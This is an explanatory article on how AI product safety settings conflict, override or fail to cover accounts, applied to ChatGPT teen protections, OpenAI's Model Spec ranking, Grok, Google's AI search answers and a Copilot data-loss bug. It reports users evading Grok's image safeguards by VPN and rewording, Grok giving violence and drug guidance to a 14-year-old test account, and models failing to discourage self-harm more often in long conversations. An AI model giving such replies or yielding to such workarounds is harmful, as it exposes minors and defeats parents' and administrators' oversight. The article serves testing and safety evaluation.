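A firewall checks each packet of data entering or leaving a network against an ordered list of rules, and the first match determines whether the packet passes, as in first-applicable. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) calls a rule shadowed when an earlier rule with a different action matches every packet that it matches, so the shadowed rule never takes effect. The paper treats this as a critical error because the firewall may block traffic that the administrator meant to accept, or the reverse. Large organizations may have hundreds of firewall rules, written by different administrators at different times.

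If the earlier rule has the same action, Al-Shaer and colleagues call the later one redundant, since removing it would change nothing. If each rule matches only some of the other's packets and their actions differ, the two are correlated, and their order decides what happens to packets that match both. The age mode and the flirtatious persona are correlated because the age mode covers teenagers with any persona, while the persona covers people of any age who choose it. They conflict only for teenagers who choose that persona.

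Shadowing can also occur between firewalls. A firewall nearer the source of the traffic may block packets that a later one would accept, and someone who inspects only the later firewall will find nothing wrong with its rules. In the same way, a school's restriction could block something that a student's personal setting allows.

A tester can adapt the method to an AI product:

1. List the requests that the setting should affect, including the accounts, features, subjects and times it covers.
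2. List every rule that can decide those requests before the setting does, or override its result.
3. Cross off the requests that those rules decide, counting all the rules together.
4. If no requests are left, the setting can't take effect in this configuration.
5. If some are left, pick one and run it with the setting on and then off, to check that the result changes. If the setting works through the model, this takes repeated runs.

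Suppose a parent schedules Study hours from 8 to 9 p.m. and Quiet hours from 7:30 p.m. to 7 a.m. Study hours should affect new conversations between 8 and 9, but Quiet hours blocks them all, so the study schedule has no effect. If the parent moves the start of Quiet hours to 8:30, Study hours takes effect from 8 to 8:30.

OpenAI lets parents add more than one block of Quiet hours, so the rules need to be considered together. If one block runs from 7:30 to 8:30 and another from 8:30 to 10, neither covers the whole study hour, but together they do. A tester who compared the settings two at a time would find only partial overlaps and miss the shadowing.

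Which setting wins can also depend on the account. If an age mode always overrides a persona's permission for romance, that permission has no effect for teenagers but may work normally for adults. A tester who used only adult accounts would report that it works.

In a product that allows everything no rule denies, a switch that can only return "permit" or "not applicable" never changes a decision, however the other settings are configured. A "romance allowed" switch in such a product would have no effect unless it also did something such as turning off a filter or adding text to the prompt.

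### Who controls "Reduce sensitive content"

The documented order for ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting depends on the type of account. According to OpenAI, these people can change it:

| Account | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|
| Teen account in age mode, with no linked parent | The teen can't turn it off |
| Teen account linked to a parent | The parent may be able to; the teen can't |
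| Account under a workspace setting | The administrator; members may not be able to |
| Adult's personal account | The account holder |

If OpenAI's system predicts that an eligible account belongs to someone under 18, the age mode follows that prediction rather than the date of birth the account holder entered. An adult wrongly predicted to be under 18 can override the prediction by verifying their age.

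While the setting is on, ChatGPT may be more cautious about graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. Turning it off removes that extra caution but leaves the other teen protections, feature limits and safety systems in place.

Some of those remaining protections cover the same subjects as the setting. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 also restrict romantic roleplay, and since August 2026 they have covered romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence, and suggestions that ChatGPT has feelings. If the model follows these rules, a parent who turns the setting off should see little or no change in romantic roleplay. In firewall terms, the setting looks redundant on that subject. It may matter more for viral challenges or gore, but OpenAI's help pages don't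 list what changes for each subject. Common Sense Media's audit can't settle the question either, because its testers left the setting on.

There is a good reason to limit what the parent can allow. The linking process that OpenAI describes consists of sending and accepting an invitation, with no step to prove that the adult is the teenager's parent. If the linked account could override every protection, a teenager could turn them all off with the help of an older friend. The argument for giving parents more control is that they know their children better than a company does, and a rule that suits a 13-year-old may be too strict for a 17-year-old.

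The teenager can also unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the parent's control over all the settings. ChatGPT then notifies the parent. The age mode doesn't depend on the link, so its own protections should remain.

OpenAI's documentation leaves several conflicts undecided:

- A parent turns the setting off, but the teen also uses ChatGPT through a school workspace that applies its own safeguard. OpenAI explains that the workspace can lock the member's personal setting, but not whether it also outranks the parent's choice.
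- A parent turns the setting off, and then someone unlinks the accounts. For Health, OpenAI specifies that unlinking removes the parent's restriction. It gives no equivalent rule for "Reduce sensitive content", so it is unclear whether the safeguard comes back on.
- A parent finds that the switch isn't available. OpenAI writes only that parents "may be able to" turn it off and does not list the conditions.

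OpenAI lets each teen link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so two parents can't give the same account contradictory settings. This avoids the need for a rule about whose settings win when separated parents disagree, but it leaves one of them without access to the controls.

### How OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions

The help pages don't cover a persona that conflicts with the age mode. That conflict falls partly under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

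1. Root rules are fixed, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as those against helping with serious violence.
2. System rules also come from OpenAI, but can vary with the surface or with characteristics of the user, such as age.
3. Developer instructions come from the companies and people who build products on OpenAI's models.
4. User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
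5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, overrides the guideline against swearing.

Quoted text, web pages and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. The summary of the August 2026 update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes clearer rules for how models should relate to teenagers and mentions no change to the ranking.

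To apply the ranking, a model gathers every instruction that might be relevant and discards any that conflict with a higher level. This resembles first-applicable with the highest authority listed first. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. But if two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which is closer to deny-overrides.

Inaction can be unsafe. A teenager who asks what to do about a friend who has taken too many pills needs an answer. OpenAI separately promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, so it presumably wants ChatGPT to respond in such a case.

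An access-control rule has an explicit condition, and software can check whether a request meets it. Under the Model Spec, by contrast, a higher-ranked instruction overrides a lower one that conflicts with its wording or implied intent. The model has to judge whether the instructions conflict before it can apply the ranking, so two models could apply the same ranking and reach different results.

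OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced the Under-18 Principles for users aged 13 to 17, which put teen safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as safeguards in addition to the hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. The trade publication CDO Magazine reports that, under the principles, models should avoid immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy with teenagers, even when the user calls the request fictional or educational.

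In the December 2025 version, OpenAI explains that the system can direct the model to follow the Under-18 Principles in a particular conversation, so the model doesn't necessarily have to work out the user's age. A missing or mistaken signal would undermine the ranking before the model compares any instructions.

A persona ranks much lower. OpenAI commits that customization and personalization in its own consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level. So in the roleplay example, the age rule should win and the model should refuse the romance. It could still keep the persona's accent or sense of humour, because the ranking applies to individual instructions rather than to the persona as a whole.

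The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, but it has no level for a parent or a school administrator. Their choices presumably reach the model, if at all, through messages that OpenAI writes. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model rather than the entire product, which also includes features such as memory, along with monitoring and enforcement. Because the ranking can't settle a dispute between a parent and a school, code outside the model has to settle it first.

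### Do models follow the ranking?

A model learns the ranking in training, so it may not apply it as consistently as ordinary code would.

In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of test scenarios that tries to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reported these overall compliance rates:

| Model | Compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
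| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5 and later models followed the Model Spec more consistently than earlier ones, and that they also got better at respecting the ranking. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after they were trained, though OpenAI considers that effect small. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points below GPT-5 Thinking, but a gap that small could be chance.

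These figures are only indirect evidence about conflicts between settings. They cover the whole Model Spec, including honesty and writing style, so a model could score 87% overall and do much better or worse when a persona conflicts with an age rule. They also aren't failure rates for everyday use, because OpenAI designed the scenarios to cover many rules rather than to match what people usually ask. OpenAI also wrote the rules and trained the models.

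A more direct test would keep the request the same and swap the levels of two harmless commands that can't both be followed, such as "answer in French" and "answer in English". Each command would appear once in the system message and once in the user's message. Instructions about romantic roleplay would work less well. If the system message forbids it and the user asks for it, a model that always refuses would pass without using the ranking. If the system message permits it and the user asks the model to avoid it, refusing is also reasonable, because permission isn't an order. The tester should also vary which command comes last, since a model that simply obeys the latest message would sometimes appear to follow the ranking.

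A model that enforces an age rule almost every time can still fail when a teenager keeps trying. Suppose it blocks 99% of attempts to get around an under-18 rule. If the attempts are independent, a teenager who tries 50 times has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A working feature gate would block all 50 attempts.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec. Training can lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. Finally, training can't cover every context. This matters especially for combinations of settings, because a model may have seen many examples of the age rules and many of a persona, but few of the two together.

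### Overrides that users can't see

A user may never find out that another setting has overridden theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about messages that OpenAI or a developer has added to the conversation. OpenAI may also insert a system message into a developer's request without the developer knowing that it exists or what it contains. A developer who writes "always stay in character" could see the model break character and have no way to find the instruction that caused it.

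Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should say explicitly when an instruction is beyond its abilities, but it should typically ignore, without comment, an instruction that a higher-level one overrides. This keeps conversations from filling up with notices about conflicts that most people don't care about, but a user may be unable to tell whether a setting was overridden or is broken.

OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Model Spec. It promises further transparency when it significantly changes that behaviour, for example by using system messages. It encourages developers and workspace administrators to follow the same principles but doesn't require them to, so a student may learn less about an override in a school workspace or another company's app than in a personal ChatGPT account.

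## Which accounts and features a setting covers

A setting can work as designed, with nothing overriding it, and still not cover the account or feature where the harm occurs. Suppose a parent turns on Study mode for a 14-year-old, who then asks for a finished essay inside a Project, a ChatGPT workspace that keeps related chats and files together. OpenAI applies the parent's setting only to the main chat, so the conversation in the Project doesn't start in Study mode. Testing the setting in the main chat wouldn't reveal this problem.

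### ChatGPT's settings by surface

A surface is a place where people use a product, such as its app, website or voice mode. This table shows which parts of ChatGPT each setting covers, according to OpenAI's help page on parental controls. "Not stated" means OpenAI doesn't mention the combination.

| Setting | Main chat | GPTs and Projects | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study mode and Study hours | Cover new conversations | Don't cover | Not stated |
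| Quiet hours | Covers | Not stated, but the block is on all use of ChatGPT | Covers |
| Image generation | Covers | Not stated | Covers |
| Alerts about disordered eating | Cover | Not stated | Don't cover |
| Codex network access | No effect | No effect | Covers connections made by code |
| Cloud browser | No effect | No effect | Covers the built-in browser |

The alerts also don't cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI doesn't list this exclusion for self-harm alerts, so a parent can't assume that the two kinds of alert have the same coverage.

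The two network settings in the last rows leave search, plugins and apps available, and the parental controls have no separate switches for them.

All of these settings apply to an account rather than a person, so the parent's Quiet hours presumably don't work if a teenager opens a second account or uses ChatGPT without logging in.

### Grok's app, website and X account

Common Sense Media tested Grok up to January 2026 and found that its restrictions for teenagers depended heavily on whether they used the app or the website. The app asked users for their age, and those who gave an age under 18 got the default chat, two children's voice modes, one companion character and, on the paid plan, image generation. The website didn't ask for an age, so the same teenager could open the adult companions and the conspiracy, romantic and sexual modes there.

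The @grok account on X had looser limits than the app. It reinforced stereotypes more often, mimicked accents, and was less firm in saying that well-known hoaxes were false. It also gave specific guidance on violence and illegal drugs to a tester whose account was set to age 14. Because @grok's replies can be public, teenagers may also read replies to other people's prompts, whatever restrictions apply to their own Grok accounts.

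A setting may also apply only in certain places. In January 2026, X restricted @grok from making explicit images of real people in places where such images are illegal. Some users got around the safeguards with virtual private networks, which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else, and others did so by rewording their requests.

Adding the app's age question to the website would have closed the widest gap, but it wouldn't have made Grok safe for teenagers. They could enter a false age, and testers got harmful replies in the app even with a stated age of 14 and Kids Mode on.

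### AI answers in Google Search

Parents and schools can turn off Gemini, Google's chatbot, but they can't turn off the AI answers in Google Search. Common Sense Media (2026) reported this in July after testing AI Overview, which summarizes search results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on accounts set up for users aged 11 and 15, with Google's SafeSearch filter configured for them.

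AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments in the test. A school that had turned off Gemini to stop this kind of homework help would still have AI Mode on its laptops. Google's AI answers also missed clear signs of suicidal thinking and validated disordered eating, and some recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed permanently in 2023.

The missing control affects many minors. In a Common Sense Media survey earlier in 2026, 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used or interacted with AI summaries in search results, more than any other form of AI. Common Sense Media wants Google to turn the features off by default for minors' accounts and give families and schools a way to control them.

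The same gap can exist between companies' products. A parent may require Study mode in ChatGPT, but the teenager can still paste the assignment into Google, where the setting has no effect.

### The Copilot email defect

OpenAI states on its help page that Study mode doesn't cover Projects, so a careful reader can find that gap. In early 2026, Microsoft had a gap in coverage that contradicted what its customers had configured.

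Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search and summarize a user's work email and documents. Companies can label an email confidential and keep Copilot from processing anything with that label by writing a data loss prevention policy, a rule about where sensitive material may go. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes one such policy, which covers emails, Office files and PDFs.

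The policy failed for two folders, Sent Items and Drafts, where Copilot Chat picked up labelled emails. Microsoft attributed this to a "code issue". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that inboxes were unaffected. Customers first reported the problem on January 21. Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3 and has since deployed a fix.

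An administrator could easily have tested the policy without finding the defect. If they sent a labelled email to a test account and asked Copilot to summarize it, the message would be in the inbox and Copilot would correctly leave it out. But the policy failed to protect the sender's copy, which had the same label. A thorough test would put a labelled message in every folder and repeat the request for each.

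The harm was probably limited. In a statement published by WFMD, a US radio station, Microsoft said the affected messages were ones the user had written and stored in Outlook's desktop version. The summaries therefore presumably went to people who could already open the emails, although TechRadar points out that sent messages may include the incoming mail they answer. But the companies had written these policies to keep confidential text away from Copilot even when the user was allowed to read it.

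### How ChatGPT determines an account's age

Many of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers apply only if the product has classified the account correctly. It can use three kinds of information about age, and a parent's link adds a fourth condition for some features. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), a set of notes from a meeting with European online-safety workers, gives plain definitions of the three age checks:

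| Information | Where it comes from | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | The user enters it, usually as a date of birth | An age from 13 to 17 puts the account in the age mode |
| Predicted age | A model estimates it from behaviour and account details | Can put an account in the age mode despite an adult date of birth |
| Verified age | The user proves it with a selfie or government ID | Confirms that an adult can leave the age mode, or that a teen should stay |
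| Parent link | One person sends an invitation and the other accepts | Gives the parent access to settings and alerts |

If a teenager has no linked parent, nobody receives safety alerts about the account, and the teenager decides whether to set Study hours or Quiet hours.

The age mode has a single category for everyone from 13 to 17. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT and detected no meaningful difference in language, complexity or the topics it would discuss between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and those registered to 17-year-olds.

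OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the prediction model uses: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses. A prediction can change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move into the age mode.

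OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it has incomplete information or isn't confident about someone's age. Coverage has varied by region. In January 2026 OpenAI expected to bring age prediction to the EU "in the coming weeks", but according to the notes from the April meeting, it still wasn't available there.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. This spares adults from repeated mistakes, but it could leave a gap in families that share a login, because age prediction would no longer be running to detect a child using a parent's verified account.

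### Testing age prediction on adult accounts

Common Sense Media tested what happens when a teenager claims to be an adult. Its testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They mentioned locker combinations, middle-school homework, starting puberty and needing a parent's permission, and eventually said they were 13.

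None of the accounts moved into the age mode, and ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify their age. But its replies took the stated age into account. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one reply that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

The two results are compatible because different parts of the product produced them. The model can use an age mentioned in the conversation, but the age mode depends on the account's category, which a separate system sets. A parent who saw the reply might reasonably think the teen protections were on. A better check is the Age entry in the account settings, which shows whether ChatGPT treats the user as under 18.

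The test is good evidence that a teenager can spend a week in the adult version while giving obvious signs of their age, but it doesn't provide an error rate. ChatGPT classifies accounts rather than prompts, so 1,000 prompts from several accounts tested the classification only a few times. With three accounts, for example, a system that misses 12% of minors would miss all three about 0.2% of the time (0.12³) if its errors were independent. These accounts had similar histories and the same group of testers, so the errors were probably far from independent. If the system always made the same error on all three accounts, it would miss all three 12% of the time.

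The test can't show whether the model wrongly predicted that the accounts belonged to adults or made no new prediction within the week. A week may be too short, because the model's signals include account age and long-term patterns. That would be a partial defence at best, because OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when information is incomplete. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to clarify which accounts the system covers and how quickly the protections should start.

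### Error rates and the cost to adults

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rate. The most specific public figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that at one point the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure and includes OpenAI's response that the system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that, based on internal testing, the system could misclassify about 10% of users. That figure could include adults classified as minors, so it may not measure the same error as the 12% figure.

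Both figures date from March 2026 or earlier, and the system may have improved since. They became public because OpenAI was planning to allow erotic conversations for adults, which would have made each failure to identify a minor more harmful. The company later shelved that plan indefinitely.

Engadget applies the 12% figure to the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week and concludes that millions would have had access to erotic chats. The calculation gives 12 million, but it includes teenagers who state their real age, and they enter the age mode whatever the system predicts. If 30% of teenagers claimed to be adults (an invented figure) and the system missed 12% of them, the total would be 3.6 million. The miss rate could be higher than 12% among teenagers who lie about their age, since the stated age is one of the signals.

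OpenAI could catch more minors by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but this would also put more adults in the age mode. Better Internet for Kids' notes put the number of weekly users at about 900 million. If 100 million are teenagers, the other 800 million are mostly adults, and misclassifying 1% of them would affect about 8 million people.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were put in the age mode, where they couldn't discuss some mature topics. Many objected more to having to provide a selfie or ID to correct somebody else's mistake. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account rather than send a selfie.

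OpenAI uses an outside company called Persona to verify ages. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days of verification. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the selfie or ID.

These limits reduce how much privacy users give up, though users still have to trust Persona with the material. Verification isn't available to every account. OpenAI says adults can verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the age mode, but it tells other users to check whether the option is available to them. A temporary fault in the mobile apps made checking harder by showing "Verify age" to some people who couldn't use it.

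### What changes when an account leaves the age mode

An account leaves the age mode when ChatGPT identifies its holder as 18 or older. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic transition, which OpenAI is introducing gradually. It affects several settings at once:

| Setting or feature | What happens |
|---|---|
| Teen protections | Switch off |
| Reduce sensitive content | Switches off, but the account holder can turn it back on |
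| Parent link and the parent's access to settings | End, unless the account holder later accepts a new invitation |
| Study hours and Quiet hours set by a parent | Stop managing the account |
| Safety alerts to the parent | Stop |
| Other account settings | Stay as they were |

Turning "Reduce sensitive content" back on restores that safeguard but not all the other teen protections. Adults can also use Trusted Contact, a separate feature that the account holder has to set up. It lets them choose someone for ChatGPT to notify about a serious concern involving suicide.

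A setting can start to have an effect without being changed. Common Sense Media found that the personalized ads setting was on by default in the teen accounts it created. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads to accounts in the age mode, and the testers saw none on free accounts for 13-year-olds, so the setting seems to do nothing while the age mode applies. If a free account later becomes an adult account, the setting doesn't reset, so it would presumably start to affect the ads the user sees.

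The transition is reasonable for someone who has turned 18. But if ChatGPT mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the transition removes the teen protections, the parent's controls and the alerts all at once. OpenAI reduces this risk by notifying the account holder and any linked parent about a week in advance and reminding the account holder close to the date.

The parent can't stop the change alone because only the teenager can complete the age check, and a teenager who wants fewer restrictions has little reason to do so. If the teenager verifies their age after the transition, the protections can return, but the family may need to link the accounts again.

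### Multiplying the conditions

ChatGPT alerts a parent only if it classifies the account as a minor's, the parent has linked to the account, alerts are on, and the system detects the crisis. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists several unknowns, including how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use a false age or aren't logged in, how many families have linked accounts, and how often the system misses an alert it should send.

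The chances below are therefore invented. Each one applies only to the minors who met all the earlier conditions, and the last column starts with 1,000 minors who each have a conversation that should lead to an alert:

| Condition | Invented chance | Minors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT classifies the account as a minor's | 0.90 | 900 |
| A parent has linked to the account | 0.30 | 270 |
| Alerts are on | 0.95 | 257 |
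| The system detects the crisis | 0.80 | 205 |

The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.2052, or about 21%. A company could accurately report that its detector catches 80% of crises while parents receive alerts for only about a fifth of them.

The result is even lower when a setting doesn't cover every part of a product. If one in ten conversations about disordered eating took place in ChatGPT Work, where those alerts aren't available, the 21% would fall to about 18%.

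Multiplying separately published averages could give the wrong answer, because the conditions may be related. Parents who link accounts may also be more likely to make sure their child enters a real date of birth. Suppose 30% of all minors have a linked parent and ChatGPT classifies all of that group correctly. The first two conditions would then both hold for 30% of minors rather than 27%, and the overall figure would rise to about 23%.

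Protections that don't need a parent depend on fewer conditions. If the "Reduce sensitive content" setting had the same invented chances of reaching the right account (0.9), being on (0.95) and working in a given conversation (0.8), it would succeed about 68% of the time.

With these numbers, linking more families' accounts could help more than improving the crisis detector. A perfect detector would raise the share of cases that lead to an alert from 21% to only 26%. Doubling the share of families with linked accounts, from 30% to 60%, would raise it to 41% with the same detector.

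## How timing and conversation history change a setting's effect

Suppose two 15-year-olds have ChatGPT accounts with identical settings, both linked to a parent's account and with safety alerts on. One parent linked the accounts last month, and the other did so twenty minutes ago. If both teenagers disclose a crisis tonight, the alerts may be working only for the one whose account was linked last month.

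A setting's effect can depend on when someone chose it and what the user has written since, neither of which the configuration records. A setting may take hours to start working, or apply only to new conversations. It may also depend on a clock or counter that resets. The model's replies also depend on earlier messages and saved memories.

### Delayed activation

OpenAI has described at least three delays in ChatGPT:

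| Change | How long it can take |
|---|---|
| A parent and teen link their accounts | Up to a few hours before OpenAI can send alerts |
| An adult proves their age to leave the age mode | Up to an hour before the account updates |
| The age prediction system assesses an account | Up to two weeks |

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) gives the two-week figure for age prediction. This weakens Common Sense Media's test of the feature, which lasted a week and may have ended before the system made a prediction. OpenAI told Fried that users get some added content protections before a prediction is made, though these are weaker than those in the age mode. But Common Sense Media's testers saw no extra safeguards on the accounts they had registered as adults.

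A feature can also launch weeks after it is announced. OpenAI announced alerts about disordered eating on August 18, 2026, but they launched on September 10, according to Common Sense Media. A parent who linked accounts in August could easily have assumed that the alerts were already working.

### Changes that reach only new conversations

OpenAI warns that a changed setting may apply only to new conversations, but doesn't list which settings work this way. If a parent turns on a restriction at dinner, the teenager may be able to avoid it by continuing a chat from that afternoon. An old chat can also stay restricted after the parent lifts the restriction.

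A changed setting may not take effect in chats that are already open, and testers can easily miss this if they start a new chat after every change. To check for it, they can leave a chat open, turn the setting on, and send the same prompt in the old chat and a new one. Earlier messages in the old chat might also affect the reply, so testers need a comparison chat with the same earlier messages, on an account where the setting was already on when the chat began.

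### Clocks and counters

Quiet hours follow the time zone on the teenager's device. If a parent in New York schedules Quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., a teenager whose phone is set to Los Angeles time can use ChatGPT for three more hours, and one whose phone is set to Tokyo time can use it all night. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to enforce the parent's schedule instead of relying on the device's clock. This would close the gap, but a family that flies to Los Angeles might want the schedule to move with them.

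Common Sense Media concluded that break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens appear to track the length of a single chat, so opening a new one would reset the count. OpenAI described them as reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which a parent would probably take to mean time spent in the app. Across nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw only two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages (about an hour and a half). They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over different chats.

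This is plausible, but two reminders are weak evidence. If reminders appeared randomly at a rate of two per 2,000 prompts, a run of 400 prompts would contain none about 67% of the time. A better test would be to send the same 200 messages at the same pace, in one chat on some accounts and across ten chats on others.

### The parental alert tests

In the first of two tests of parental alerts, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers followed four scripts, about a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a 13-year-old who self-harms, and two older teenagers with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

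The other evidence comes from the audit's general mental-health testing, which produced four alerts on two accounts:

| | Blank accounts | Account used before the teen launch | Account used after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | More than a dozen | 1 | 1 |
| Plan | Free | Paid | Paid |
| Amount of use | One conversation of up to an hour | 990 prompts over several weeks | 450 prompts |
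| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Not given | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure, and the other arrived three days after it. After the launch, an alert about self-harm and an alert about disordered eating each arrived within an hour of testing on that subject. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and no more arrived as the crisis conversations continued.

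The auditors inferred that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months only for homework might be no better protected at a first disclosure than the blank accounts were. The auditors didn't test an account like that.

OpenAI says the testers started too soon. It told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later updated its help page to mention a delay. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, OpenAI says "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the parental controls were active. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes a representative who attributed the delay to identity checks meant to avoid linking a teenager to the wrong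 adult. OpenAI's help page describes linking only as an invitation and its acceptance. The representative said that once accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

Common Sense Media then checked its records and found that some of the blank accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation.

Both explanations predict silence for the accounts linked for less than three hours, so those accounts can't show which is right. The accounts linked for longer count against OpenAI's explanation, but it's unclear how strongly. Common Sense Media didn't publish how many accounts were in each group, or whether the three hours had passed before the disclosures or only by the end of the conversation. OpenAI's "approximately three hours" also isn't a firm maximum.

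Suppose four accounts had been linked for long enough. A working alert system that catches half of the conversations it should flag would miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that catches only a fifth would miss all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A weak detector could therefore send no alerts for any of the four accounts, even if it didn't use account history.

The number of prompts could also explain the difference. The two heavily used accounts sent 792 prompts that warranted a crisis resource and produced four alerts, about one per 200 prompts. If 12 blank accounts each sent 30 such prompts (the 30 is an invented figure), that rate would produce no alerts about 16% of the time. The calculation is crude because messages in one conversation aren't independent, but it shows that a dozen short conversations can't rule out chance.

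Some of the dates also complicate the auditors' inference. Common Sense Media dates the post-launch self-harm alert to August 28, three days after that round of testing began, so the account had days of history rather than weeks unless testers had already been using it. Any eating-disorder conversations before September 10 took place before alerts for that topic existed. The two groups of accounts were also on different plans, so a difference between free and paid accounts remains possible.

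### A test that separates delay from history

To separate the two explanations, a tester has to vary the age of the link and the account's history independently:

1. Create all the accounts on the same day, with the same plan, registered age and settings.
2. For three weeks, hold sensitive conversations on half of them and leave the other half blank. Don't link any of them yet.
3. Link half of each group to parent accounts two days before the test, and the other half 30 minutes before it.
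4. Run the same 15-minute crisis script on every account.
5. Record any alerts for a week, since one of the audit's alerts took three days.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Account | If only the delay matters | If only history matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, linked 30 minutes before | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Blank, linked two days before | Alert | No alert | No alert |
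| Sensitive history, linked 30 minutes before | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Sensitive history, linked two days before | Alert | Alert | Alert |

The blank accounts with a two-day-old link are the most informative because the two explanations predict different results for them. They are also easy to create. If those accounts get no alerts but the ones with sensitive history do, the auditors are probably right. Another group with three weeks of homework chats would show whether ordinary history makes any difference.

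If alerts for the accounts linked 30 minutes before the disclosure arrive several hours later, OpenAI is checking earlier messages once the link becomes active. If those alerts never arrive, a disclosure made during the delay does not trigger an alert, even after the link is active.

Every group needs several accounts, because an alert system that usually works will still miss some conversations. OpenAI could run this test more easily than outside researchers could, and it could warn its human reviewers that the crises were staged.

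### Long conversations

The model's replies can change over a conversation even if every setting was active from the start. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later rated GPT-5 as more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

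Outside researchers still find that conversation length affects how models respond. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm connected with chatbot use. The researchers stopped each transcript at one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies. The figure rose to 41.1% when models received another 350 earlier messages.

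A model might be copying the bad replies already in those transcripts, most of which came from the older GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found that another 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points and reduced how often the model discouraged harm by a similar amount. These are changes in conversations chosen because they went badly, and the automated judge agreed with human raters only about 78% of the time, so these results don't show how often models fail ordinary users.

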